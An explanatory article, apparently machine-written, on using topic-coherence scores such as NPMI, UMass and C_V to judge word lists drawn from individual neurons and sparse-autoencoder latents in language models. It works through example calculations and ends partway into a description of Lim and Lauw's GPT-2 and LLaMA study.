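# Using topic-coherence scores to judge claims about individual neurons in language models

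## Neurons, topic models and the idea of judging a neuron by its words

Topic-coherence scores rate how well the words in a short list belong together. For example, "movie, film, oscar" should score higher than "movie, gravel, Tuesday". Researchers in text analysis devised these scores for topic models, which are programs that sort a collection of documents by theme and describe each theme by its most typical words. Since about 2023, a few researchers have also used the scores to rate the words tied to a single neuron in a language model. They treat a high score as evidence that the neuron stands for something a person can name.

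Little published work directly uses topic-coherence scores to judge claims about individual neurons. Most of the evidence on coherence scores comes from topic models, and much of the work on interpreting language models has moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder latents. The relevant evidence is therefore split among topic models, neurons and latents, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the others.

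### What a neuron is, and what it would be "about"

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a long vector at each position, and each layer adds to that vector. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. The other part, usually called the feed-forward part or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix of input weights, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a matrix of output weights.

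A neuron is one of the numbers in the MLP's middle layer. It has input weights w, which determine what activates it, and output weights v, which determine its effect when active. Its activation is a = g(w · x), and it adds a times v to the running vector.

People who look at what activates a neuron often conclude that it is "about" something, such as cinema or legal language. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give usable criteria for judging such a claim. They want a description of the inputs that activate a component, and it has to make sense on varied text, possibly including text written specially to test it. They also want a description of what the component does to later layers, which should fit with the first description. (They add that the components together should account for a significant portion of what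 the layer does.) They wrote this about components extracted from a network, but the demands on individual components suit neurons just as well. These demands are strong, so being active on some film reviews is not enough to show that a neuron is about cinema.

Many neurons fail this test badly because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Someone who checked only a handful of examples could easily see one of these four and look no further. Image models have polysemantic neurons too. One neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

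The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of many neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 axes, but it has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, each of which can represent a feature. If most features are absent most of the time, the small overlaps between directions cause little interference, because only a few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, individual neurons are the wrong place to look for features, because each neuron takes part in many of them.

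A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that mixes A with B, even though there is no superposition. The same group also trained models that had no superposition and still found polysemantic neurons.

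### The latent as a replacement

If features are directions, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active parts out of a large stock. In symbols, it approximates the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that tells how strongly that part is active on this input. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises activity, so that most of the f values are zero most of the time. Each learned part, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. (Bricken and colleagues call it a feature, a word that other authors also use for whatever the network "really" represents.)

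In their own experiment, the group trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. The autoencoders had from 512 to 131,072 latents. The group examined one run with 4,096 latents in detail and argued that its typical latent was interpretable, and more so than the neurons. They stayed agnostic on whether a network is in some deep sense made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

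Much interpretability research now studies latents where it used to study neurons. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder introduces its own approximation errors and requires a lot of computation, and analyzes the model's own weights instead.

The move to latents did not give researchers a way to tell good units from bad ones. In most of machine learning, a researcher can check whether a method works by looking at the loss on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a comparable number for their autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory. Nobody can read through all the units, because a layer can have thousands of neurons and an autoencoder many more latents. An automatic score that is quick to compute might help, and researchers in topic modelling already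 had one.

### Topic models

A topic model finds topics in a collection of unlabeled documents. It represents each document as a mixture of topics, so a newspaper article might be three quarters film and one quarter football. Each topic is a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, with high weights on the words typical of it. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (Wu, Nguyen and Luu, 2024) gives the example of a topic whose highly weighted words include "movie", "film" and "oscar". The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the program estimates the weights and mixtures from how words occur together. The classic version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003.

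Nobody can read a weighting over tens of thousands of words, so people name a topic from its heaviest words, commonly the top ten. Coherence scores grew out of this habit. Since there are no correct topics to check against, researchers used to evaluate topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents, but Wu and colleagues recount that this measure often contradicted what human readers thought of the topics. Researchers then turned to whether the top words were related to one another.

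In a neural topic model, a neural network does the same job. An encoder turns a document into its mixture of topics, θ, and a decoder turns the mixture into a probability for every word. In the basic design, the decoder is softmax(βθ), where β is a table of weights with a row for each word and a column for each topic. Softmax converts scores into probabilities that sum to one. The table below shows this calculation for an invented six-word vocabulary and the article that is three quarters film and one quarter football.

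| Word | Film weight | Football weight | Score in the article | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| film | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| oscar | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| match | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| league | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| striker | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The score for "movie" is ¾ × 2.0 + ¼ × 0.0 = 1.50, and the other scores in the column are calculated the same way. If an article is entirely about film, its scores equal the film weights. The film topic is therefore a neuron in the layer just before the output, and switching on only that neuron and sorting the vocabulary by score produces the topic's word list. Lim and Lauw (2023) note in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models* that researchers often read topics from the decoder weights of individual neurons.

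A neuron in a transformer also has output weights. Multiplying them by the model's output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, gives another column of token scores. Sorting that column produces a word list that looks just like a topic, so it is natural to use the tools that rate topics.

The resemblance has limits. In the neural topic model, topics connect directly to words. In a transformer, unless the neuron is in the last layer, its output passes through later layers that can amplify, cancel or reuse it. The training objectives also differ. A topic model learns its weights in order to reproduce which words a document contains, and that pushes each topic towards words that occur together. A transformer's neuron only has to help predict the next token. It may do this by making some tokens less likely, or by passing a signal to a neuron three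 layers later, and nothing in the training requires the tokens it promotes most to share a theme.

### How the scores reached neurons

Researchers read word lists off transformer weights before anyone scored the lists. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI-safety company Conjecture, published a post about doing this with singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into separate directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along each. They applied it to the weight matrices of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI, and projected each direction onto the vocabulary to get a list of words. Many of the lists had an obvious theme, while lists from random matrices had none. They estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

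The post computes no coherence scores. Its lists were judged mostly by reading them, with some help from GPT-3 as an automatic labeller. Nor does the post treat neurons as good units. It applies the same projection to single neurons, finds most of them highly polysemantic, and recommends directions instead. At the time, it was unclear why singular directions should line up with features at all. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, another 2026 conference paper, finds that they do in a model whose features can be observed directly, and derives conditions under which to expect this. That work concerns attention, not MLP neurons.

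The link to topic models came from a reader, Tan Zhi Xuan, who commented under the post as xuan and is now an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore. In what xuan called "only a half-formed thought", the diagrams looked like the displays of topics in LDA papers, and MLPs and attention heads might be learning something like topic models, so the methods for evaluating topics might be worth trying. Xuan cited two papers on those methods, one from 2009 that tested topics on human readers and one from 2014 that automated the judgement. The comment probably dates from 2023, not the year of the post, because *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, which appears to run from newest to oldest, places it after a discussion from February 2023.

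The first systematic attempt followed in December 2023, when Lim and Lauw presented their search for coherent topics in the neurons of GPT-2 and LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They cite Millidge and Black among related work, but they justify the method by the similarity between a transformer's neurons and the decoder of a neural topic model. Anyone who knew both fields could have noticed this similarity, so the comment probably did not lead to the paper.

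Topic modelling has since borrowed from interpretability research too. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topic models out of sparse autoencoders, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) goes further and treats the two as the same thing. The first paper criticises existing topic models for presenting a topic as a weighted list of words, which leaves little room for abstract concepts and finer shades of meaning. If this is a problem for topics, it is probably also a problem for scoring neurons by their words.

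### The list, the unit and the explanation

When someone reports that a neuron "scored well", it helps to ask whether the score applies to the top-word list, the neuron or latent itself, or a written explanation. For a top-word list, the question is whether the words belong together. For a neuron or latent, Bricken and colleagues ask whether it becomes active under conditions that a person can state and affects the output in a way that fits. A written explanation, such as "this neuron responds to discussion of cinema", can be accurate, too broad or wrong.

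A coherence score rates only a list of words. It is computed from the list and a reference corpus, the collection of text in which one counts how often those words occur together, without using the network. Suppose two neurons have the same ten top words, meaning the words they promote most, and all ten are about film. One neuron is active only in passages about cinema, while the other is also active in HTTP requests and Korean text. Any coherence formula and reference corpus will give both neurons the same score.

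The opposite mismatch is also possible. A latent that is active only at the start of quoted speech would be very easy to interpret and could be described in a few words. But quoted speech can be about anything, so the words the latent promotes would have no topic in common, and the list might well get a low coherence score.

A coherence score is even less informative about whether an explanation is accurate. A person or a language model may look at the film list and write "entertainment", which is too broad, or "the Academy Awards", which is too narrow. The score is the same in either case because it was calculated before the explanation was written.

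These concerns were minor for topic models, where coherence scores originated. A topic is a weighting over words, so a list of its highest-weighted words shows part of the topic itself. But a neuron is a step in a computation, and its word list is one view of that step. We need experiments to find out how much of the neuron the list captures.

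## From a neuron to a word list to a coherence score

To give a neuron a coherence score, a researcher first turns the neuron into a list of words. With most formulas, the researcher then scores every pair of words in the list by how often the two occur together in a reference corpus, and averages the results. The formulas are fairly settled, though published versions differ in small ways that matter. Researchers agree less on how to make the list, so two people who start from the same neuron can easily end up with different words and scores.

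### Words that activate the neuron

One kind of word list comes from the neuron's inputs. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at each token, and keeps the passages where it is highest. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this method MaxAct and describe it as the prevalent one for explaining neurons and latents automatically. To turn the passages into a word list, the researcher can take the token with the highest activation in each passage and count which words come up most. Another option is to rank words by the neuron's average activation over all their occurrences. The two rankings may differ a lot, because a rare word with a single very high activation can rank first by average but near the bottom by count.

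The word list also depends on the text used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. In one dataset of questions, the neurons' top-ten lists had 7,680 places in total, filled by only 4,551 different sentences. A single question about a Dr. Dre song took 56 of those places. Most sentences appeared only once or twice, so the distortion is modest, but a few odd sentences can put the same words on the word lists of dozens of neurons.

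A single word can also capture only part of what activates a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that respond to compound terms, such as "prime factors", but stay inactive when either word appears with a different partner. It tested 21 terms and found many neurons that distinguished the compound from other combinations almost perfectly. If a researcher keeps only the token where a "prime factors" neuron peaks, the list will contain "factors" without "prime", and the coherence score will depend on how well "factors" goes with the other words.

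An input-side list can also be made without any text, which takes less compute. A model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and one can rank tokens by the dot product between their embeddings and the weights that activate the unit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) does this for latents. This ranking makes most sense in early layers, where the running vector still resembles the current token's embedding.

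### Words that the neuron promotes

The other kind of list comes from the output side. It uses the neuron's output weights v and the model's output matrix, in which each token has its own row e. If one ignores the later layers, a neuron with activation a changes the token's score by

a × (e · v)

The activation a is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on e · v, and the neuron has the same list for every input. The activation determines how strongly the neuron promotes the tokens on that list. For example, if a = 2 and e · v = 0.5, the token's score rises by 1, which multiplies its odds against a token with e · v = 0 by about 2.7.

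This method is called vocabulary projection. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could make sense of the resulting lists. The study sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each neuron and looked for patterns that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and another promoted "which, whose, Which, whom, where, who, wherein".

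The students assigned 55.1 per cent of the top tokens in WikiLM to some pattern, and 37 per cent in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, the figures were 22.7 and 16 per cent. The lists clearly carry information, but people also find patterns in noise, which is a good reason to compute any coherence score on random lists as well.

Most models rescale the running vector just before they score the tokens, which complicates the projection. Geva and colleagues leave this step out and report that including it does not change their findings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, like Liu and Deng, apply it to the unit's own vector. This is also an approximation, because the model rescales the whole running vector rather than a single unit's contribution.

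Running the model avoids both this problem and the neglect of later layers. In TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues feed in 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, hold the unit at a high activation, and average the change in each token's score. The resulting list reflects how later layers process the unit's output. This takes more computation than a single matrix multiplication, and the results depend on the prompts and the chosen activation level.

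Input-side and output-side lists can describe different subjects even when both are accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes words about war. Together, the two sides suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Each list might well get a good coherence score, but neither would show the combination on its own.

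### Turning tokens into words

A raw list consists of tokens, but a reference corpus usually provides counts for words. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split "wholesale" into "whole" and "sale". On the input side, a researcher can easily recover the full word from the surrounding text. An output-side list has no surrounding text, so the researcher can either drop the pieces, which moves lower-ranked words up, or rebuild words whose pieces are all on the list, as Lim and Lauw do for LLaMA. Rebuilding may add a word that the neuron does not promote, such as "wholesale" when "whole" and "sale" are on the list for unrelated reasons.

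Geva and colleagues warn that how well people can interpret such lists may depend on the tokeniser. WikiLM has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, while GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, many of which are pieces of words. The higher share of recognisable tokens in WikiLM fits the warning, but the models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison is weak evidence about tokenisers.

The next choice is whether to remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "and" and "that". Topic modellers usually do, since these words reveal little about a document's subject. For a neuron, however, this step may delete the very words it responds to. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron active on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause, and another active on "that", "while", "neither" and "fully". With a typical stop-word list, perhaps only "fully" would survive from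 the second group. The coherence score would then measure "fully" together with the next words in the ranking, and it could be low even if the neuron's behaviour were quite regular.

Stop words can even reverse a comparison. Geva and colleagues compared the lists for single neurons with lists for the combined output of a whole layer. In GPT-2, when patterns made of stop words and punctuation counted, 46 per cent of the top tokens for layer outputs fitted a pattern, against 37 per cent for neurons. Without those patterns, the figure for layer outputs fell to 11.8 per cent, while the figure for neurons stayed at 36.7 per cent. These figures come from human annotators and are not coherence scores, but anyone who computes a coherence score also has to decide whether to count stop words and punctuation.

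A neuron's word list can also contain near-duplicates, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for "market" and "Market", each with and without a leading space. Lim and Lauw found that about 31,000 of its tokens match only 19,000 words in their Wikipedia vocabulary. One of the neurons that Geva and colleagues list promotes "Her, She, Their, her, she, They, their, they, His", which is nine tokens but only five different words, ignoring capitalization. If the researcher leaves the duplicates in and the reference corpus is all in lower case, the formula compares "she" with itself and gives that pair the highest possible score.

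Liu and Deng take the opposite approach to duplicates. One of their measures is the average similarity in spelling among a latent's top ten tokens. They treat a high value as a sign that the latent is meaningful, as when the tokens include "http", "HTTP" and "https". This is reasonable for testing whether a latent promotes a narrow set of tokens, but it would be a poor way to find a latent for cinema, because "film", "actor" and "oscar" are spelled so differently.

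### How many words, and from which end

Published lists vary widely in length. Liu and Deng use 10 tokens, Geva and colleagues use 30, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use 50 from each end of the ranking. Topic modellers commonly use 10 words, though *Improving Topic Modeling of Social Media Short Texts with Rephrasing* (2025) uses 15.

List length affects the score in two ways. A longer list includes lower-ranked words, which are usually less closely tied to the unit. It also dilutes the effect of one stray word. Suppose every pair of related words scores 0.25, and one stray word scores 0 with all the others. In a list of five, the stray word is in four of the ten pairs, and the average drops to 0.15. In a list of ten, it is in nine of the 45 pairs, and the average drops only to 0.20.

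The score also depends on whether the words are the top ten. Lim and Lauw start with 900 tokens and search among them for sets of ten words that fit together well. Such a search will find a set that scores higher than the plain top ten in almost any pool, so scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

The bottom of the ranking holds the tokens that the neuron makes less likely. Geva and colleagues give a reason to skip it. In a larger version of GPT-2, they measured how much the ten most influential neurons in the layer contributed to tokens that rose to the top of the model's predictions and stayed there, and to tokens that lost the top place. Contributions to the rising tokens averaged 1.3, with an average maximum of 8.5 and an average minimum of −4.9. Contributions to the tokens that lost the top place averaged 0.1. These tokens seem to have lost their place mainly because other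 tokens overtook them, and not because neurons made them less likely.

The last few layers were an exception. Some contributions there were strongly negative, so the bottom of the list could be worth reading. Lim and Lauw read both ends of the list in all layers but keep them separate. This is sensible, because a list that mixes promoted and suppressed words would probably get a low score even if each half had a clear theme.

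In newer models such as LLaMA, even the labels "promoted" and "suppressed" are unreliable. A neuron's activation in these models is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron promotes the words at the bottom of its list and suppresses those at the top.

### PMI, UCI and NPMI

Once there is a list, the rest is arithmetic on a reference corpus. In the simplest version, p(x) is the share of documents that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, p(x, y) would be about p(x) × p(y). Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the actual share with this expectation:

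PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the words are independent, positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if less often. *Probabilistic Coherence*, a guide to a related score, gives the example of "the" and "this". They occur together all the time in English documents, but knowing how often "the" appears in a document gives no information about "this". The pair would therefore score very high on a raw count of shared documents, but its PMI is near zero.

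PMI has an awkward preference for rare words. In a collection of 10,000 documents, two words that each occur in only one document, the same one, have a PMI of ln 10,000, about 9.2. Two words that occur in 1,000 documents, always together, have a PMI of just ln 10, about 2.3, although the evidence for a connection is far better. Normalised PMI, or NPMI, corrects the scale by dividing by the largest value that the pair could have reached:

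NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log p(x, y))

Both of these pairs now score 1. Independent words still score 0, and the score approaches −1 for words that never occur together. The base of the logarithm cancels out. A list's score is the average over all its pairs.

The following example uses three words, "market", "price" and "wholesale", from a list that Lim and Lauw extracted from a GPT-2 neuron. The counts are invented. Suppose the reference corpus has 10,000 documents, and "market" appears in 2,000 of them, "price" in 1,000 and "wholesale" in 100. Logarithms are natural.

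| Pair | Documents with both (invented) | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| market, price | 400 | 0.693 | 0.215 |
| price, wholesale | 60 | 1.792 | 0.350 |
| market, wholesale | 50 | 0.916 | 0.173 |
| Mean | | 1.134 | 0.246 |

If "market" and "price" occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the documents, or 200. They actually appear together in 400, so the PMI is ln 2 = 0.693. Dividing by −ln 0.04 = 3.219 gives a score of 0.215. "Price" and "wholesale" appear together in only 60 documents, but that is six times the 10 expected if they were independent, so they get the highest score of the three pairs.

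A duplicate word can raise the mean score without adding information to the list. In the same example, if "Market" is also on the list and the researcher treats it as a fourth word with the counts for "market", the pair "market, Market" scores 1 and the mean rises from 0.246 to 0.354.

The UCI score is the average PMI, without the normalisation. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues, 2023) defines it with base-2 logarithms and counts from a sliding window, a short stretch of text that moves through each document. If the counts in the example were numbers of windows, the UCI score would be 1.64 with base-2 logarithms and 1.13 with natural ones.

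### UMass and the order of the list

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, introduced the score now known as UMass. It uses numbers of documents directly. D(x) is the number of documents that contain x, and D(x, y) is the number that contain both. The words v₁, v₂, … are in order of rank. For every word, and for each word ranked above it, one adds the term

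log [ (D(lower word, higher word) + 1) / D(higher word) ]

The fraction is the share of documents with the higher-ranked word that also contain the lower-ranked one, apart from the +1, which prevents a logarithm of zero. Scores are usually negative, and closer to zero is better.

NPMI treats the two words in a pair alike, but UMass does not. If the example list is ranked market, price, wholesale, "market" is in the denominator twice and "price" once:

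ln(401/2000) + ln(51/2000) + ln(61/1000) = −1.61 − 3.67 − 2.80 = −8.07

The mean over the three pairs is −2.69. For the reverse order, wholesale, price, market, the sum is

ln(61/100) + ln(51/100) + ln(401/1000) = −0.49 − 0.67 − 0.91 = −2.08

and the mean is −0.69. The words and documents are the same, but the score is much better, because most documents about wholesale trade mention prices or markets and most documents that mention markets have nothing to do with wholesale trade. The mean NPMI is 0.246 in both cases.

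Mimno and colleagues used an asymmetric score for topic models because they found that what matters is how likely each word is, given the words above it. But the ranking means something different for a neuron. A topic's top words tend to be fairly common, because their weights reflect how often the words occur in the documents. Vocabulary projection has no such bias towards common words, and Geva and colleagues found groups of neurons in the upper layers that promote rare tokens. A neuron's list may therefore begin with rare words, which put small numbers in the denominators and can bring the score closer to zero. Judging such a score by values typical of topics would be a mistake.

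There appears to be no published use of UMass on the neurons of a language model. Anyone who tries it will need to check which formula they are using, because published versions differ. Mimno and colleagues sum the terms, so longer lists get more negative scores, and the topic scores they plot run from about −600 to −200. *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Embeddings for Topic Coherence* (Ding, Rapaka and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean, and its formula for a whole topic uses the lower-ranked word in the denominator. With +1 smoothing, that version gives the list "market, price, wholesale" a score of −0.69, while using the higher-ranked word in the denominator, as in the original formula, gives −2.69.

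Very common words also score well under UMass. Suppose two unrelated words each occur in 9,000 of 10,000 documents and, as chance predicts, share 8,100. Their UMass term is ln(8101/9000) = −0.11, far better than any pair in the example, while their PMI is zero. Documentation for a UMass-type score on the site Quantargo has a similar warning that a model can get good coherence fairly easily from a couple of topics dominated by the most common words. Removing stop words is therefore more important for UMass than for NPMI.

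### C_V

C_V also starts from NPMI, but it compares the words' patterns of association. Wu and colleagues give the full calculation. Each word in a list of T words gets a vector containing its NPMI with every word in the list, including itself. C_V is the average of the cosines between each of these T vectors and their sum. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

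In the example, the vector for "market" is (1, 0.215, 0.173), for "price" (0.215, 1, 0.350) and for "wholesale" (0.173, 0.350, 1). Their sum is (1.388, 1.566, 1.523). The cosines between each vector and the sum are 0.74, 0.86 and 0.83, and C_V is their mean, 0.81.

Two words can be related because they occur with the same other words, even if they seldom occur together. For example, "soda" and "lemonade" may rarely occur in the same passage, but both occur with "drink" and "ice".

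Part of the difference between the C_V of 0.81 and the NPMI of 0.246 is an artefact. Each word has an NPMI of 1 with itself, which raises the cosines used in C_V. If three words are completely independent, their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 1, 1), and C_V is 1/√3, about 0.58. For ten independent words it is 1/√10, about 0.32, and for 15 it is about 0.26. The baseline for C_V is therefore the score for independent words rather than zero, and it falls as the list gets longer.

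Researchers still use these formulas for new topic models. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026) builds its C_V vectors the same way, then repeats its comparison using average NPMI, on the grounds that automatic measures are imperfect proxies for human judgement.

### Mean embedding cosine

A coherence score can also use embeddings instead of a reference corpus. Embeddings place words with similar uses close together, so the average cosine similarity between all pairs of words in a list measures how well the words fit together. Liu and Deng compute this average over a latent's top ten tokens, using the model's own embeddings.

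Embedding cosine can give high scores to words that rarely occur together. Liu and Deng show a latent from Google's Gemma-2-9B model that promotes "favorable" and "favourable", along with "positive" and some related words in other languages. Few documents use both the American and the British spelling, so NPMI might well be low for that pair, but their embeddings are likely to be close because the two words mean the same thing.

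The measure does not distinguish a shared subject from a shared spelling. Another latent in the same set promotes words related to cold, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and has a mean cosine of 0.42. A third promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and similar fragments, and has a mean cosine of 0.48. Most people would find the latent for cold more interesting.

The score is also partly circular when the embeddings come from the same model. Gemma-2 uses a single matrix both to embed tokens and to score them as output. Vocabulary projection therefore selects tokens whose embeddings have a large dot product with one direction, which tends to make the embeddings somewhat similar to one another, and the cosine then measures that similarity. If each embedding has a cosine of 0.5 with the latent's direction and is otherwise random, any two of them will have a cosine of about 0.5² = 0.25 with each other.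 The right comparison is with lists produced by the same procedure from random directions. Embeddings from a separate source or co-occurrence counts would reduce the problem.

The scores are on such different scales that a number means little without its formula. Rahimi and colleagues scored 20 LDA topics from a standard collection of newsgroup posts and got 0.043 for NPMI, 0.512 for C_V, 0.260 for UCI, −2.338 for UMass and 0.211 for embedding cosine. The scores can also move in opposite directions. When they went from 20 to 50 topics with another topic model, ETM, the NPMI, C_V and UCI scores got worse, while the UMass and embedding cosine scores got better.

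### The reference corpus

For scores based on co-occurrence, the corpus can matter as much as the formula. An internal corpus is the topic model's training collection or held-out documents from the same source, while an external corpus is a separate collection. *Improving Neural Topic Models using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports NPMI computed on held-out documents from each dataset and on Gigaword, a large news archive. Wu and colleagues recommend a large external corpus because it reduces the influence of quirks in the training set and makes scores from different datasets easier to compare. They also recommend Palmetto, a program that computes most of the common scores from a prepared copy of Wikipedia.

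Mimno and colleagues designed UMass to be computed on the topic model's own training documents, and argue that no outside corpus is necessary. *Model Directions, Not Words* also uses the training documents to compute NPMI for its sparse-autoencoder topics. A neuron in a language model has no obvious internal corpus. The model's training text is usually enormous and often unpublished, so researchers use a substitute such as Wikipedia. A neuron that promotes programming keywords could then get a low score because Wikipedia contains little code.

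Even documents that have nothing to do with the list affect NPMI. Suppose we add 10,000 football reports to the example corpus, none of which contains "market", "price" or "wholesale". The three words now appear in a smaller share of documents, so finding them together is more surprising. The NPMI values rise to 0.354, 0.428 and 0.269, and the mean rises from 0.246 to 0.350. UMass stays the same, since it uses only documents that contain at least one of the words. In a specialised corpus such as business news, where almost every article mentions markets and prices, the same words would have lower NPMI values.

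The language of the promoted words also matters. Liu and Deng show a latent that promotes "your" in several spellings, together with words for "your" or "you" in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. This latent is easy to describe, but an English reference corpus would have few or no counts for most of the foreign words, and a stop-word filter would delete the English ones.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as occurring together. With document counts, two words occur together if they appear anywhere in the same document, even thousands of words apart. With a sliding window, they have to appear within a set distance of each other, such as 70 tokens, an example Ding and colleagues give. In long documents, many word pairs occur together by chance, and a window excludes most of them. In tweets, the two methods are nearly the same. UMass uses document counts, UCI and C_V normally use windows,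 and NPMI has no fixed convention. *Model Directions, Not Words* treats the whole document as the window, and *vMF Sentence LDA* uses a sliding one.

### Pairs that never meet

If two words never occur together, p(x, y) is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The usual remedy, called smoothing, is to add a small constant ε. In the version that Lim and Lauw use, it goes inside both logarithms:

NPMI(x, y) = log [ (p(x, y) + ε) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] / (−log (p(x, y) + ε))

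The size of ε can determine whether a list's score is positive or negative. If "market" and "wholesale" never appeared in the same document in the invented corpus, and everything else stayed the same, setting ε to 10⁻¹² would give the pair an NPMI of −0.78 and the list a mean of −0.07. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴, which is equivalent to counting one document that contains both words, would raise the pair's NPMI to −0.33 and the mean to 0.08.

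UMass has the same sensitivity. Mimno and colleagues give the counts for a poor topic from a collection of medical research abstracts. "Aging" is in 487 documents, "globin" is in 39, and no document has both. With the original +1 and "aging" ranked higher, the pair contributes ln(1/487) = −6.2. With 10⁻¹² in place of 1, it contributes −33.8, and one such pair would outweigh most of the others in the list. Rahimi and colleagues cite work from 2012 that found smaller constants tend to give better results because they put more emphasis on combinations that never occur.

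The constant also has to suit the quantity it is added to. Adding 1 to a document count is a mild correction, but Rahimi and colleagues add 1 to a probability in their printed formula for PMI. For "market" and "price", this would change the ratio inside the logarithm from 2 to 52, and the actual co-occurrence would hardly matter. Wu and colleagues print the ε in the denominator of NPMI outside the logarithm, which leaves a logarithm of zero for pairs that never occur together, the ones that need smoothing. The code may not contain these slips, but someone who implements a score from a paper could easily copy them.

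Smoothing probably matters more for neurons than for topics, because nothing in a neuron's training requires its words to occur together. Its list may include rare words, foreign words, rebuilt fragments and words from several unrelated subjects, and many pairs of these words will be missing from any reference corpus. The score for such a list can depend more on the smoothing constant than on the corpus counts.

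## Lim and Lauw's search for coherent topics in GPT-2 and LLaMA neurons

Lim and Lauw's 2023 study, which covers four sizes of GPT-2 and two of LLaMA, is the clearest direct use of a coherence score on the neurons of a language model. If a neuron promotes words from several unrelated subjects, its top words will be a mixture and will probably get a low coherence score, even if each subject is clear by itself. Lim and Lauw therefore search a much longer list of the neuron's top words for groups of ten that tend to occur together in Wikipedia, and report the NPMI of each group rather than of the top ten words.

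The approach grew out of their work on topic models. Lim and Lauw (2022), in *Towards Reinterpreting Neural Topic Models via Composite Activations*, stopped treating each neuron of a neural topic model as exactly one topic. They formed composite topics instead and chose the final set by a combinatorial search. For transformers, they assume that the token scores f produced by a neuron are a sum,

f = a + i₁ + i₂ + …

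where each i is the contribution of one topic and a is a remainder without a readable theme. The method never calculates these contributions. It looks for groups of related words among the tokens with the highest and lowest scores, where Lim and Lauw expect the topics to show.

### Four paths from a neuron to the vocabulary

Lim and Lauw get the token scores by setting one coordinate to 1 and all the others in that layer to 0, then calculating the model's output. They do this for MLP neurons and for single coordinates of the running vector, which they also call neurons. For both, they use a short path and a long one.

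| Path | Starting point | Steps before the output matrix | Starting points in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-I | An MLP neuron | The neuron's own output weights | 36,864 |
| Hi-C | An MLP neuron | Its output weights, then all later layers | 36,864 |
| Lo-I | A coordinate of the running vector | One layer | 9,216 |
| Lo-C | A coordinate of the running vector | That layer and all later layers | 9,216 |

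"Hi" and "Lo" refer to the MLP's higher dimension (3,072 in GPT-2 small) and the running vector's lower dimension (768). "I" means immediate and "C" means complete. Hi-I is ordinary vocabulary projection.
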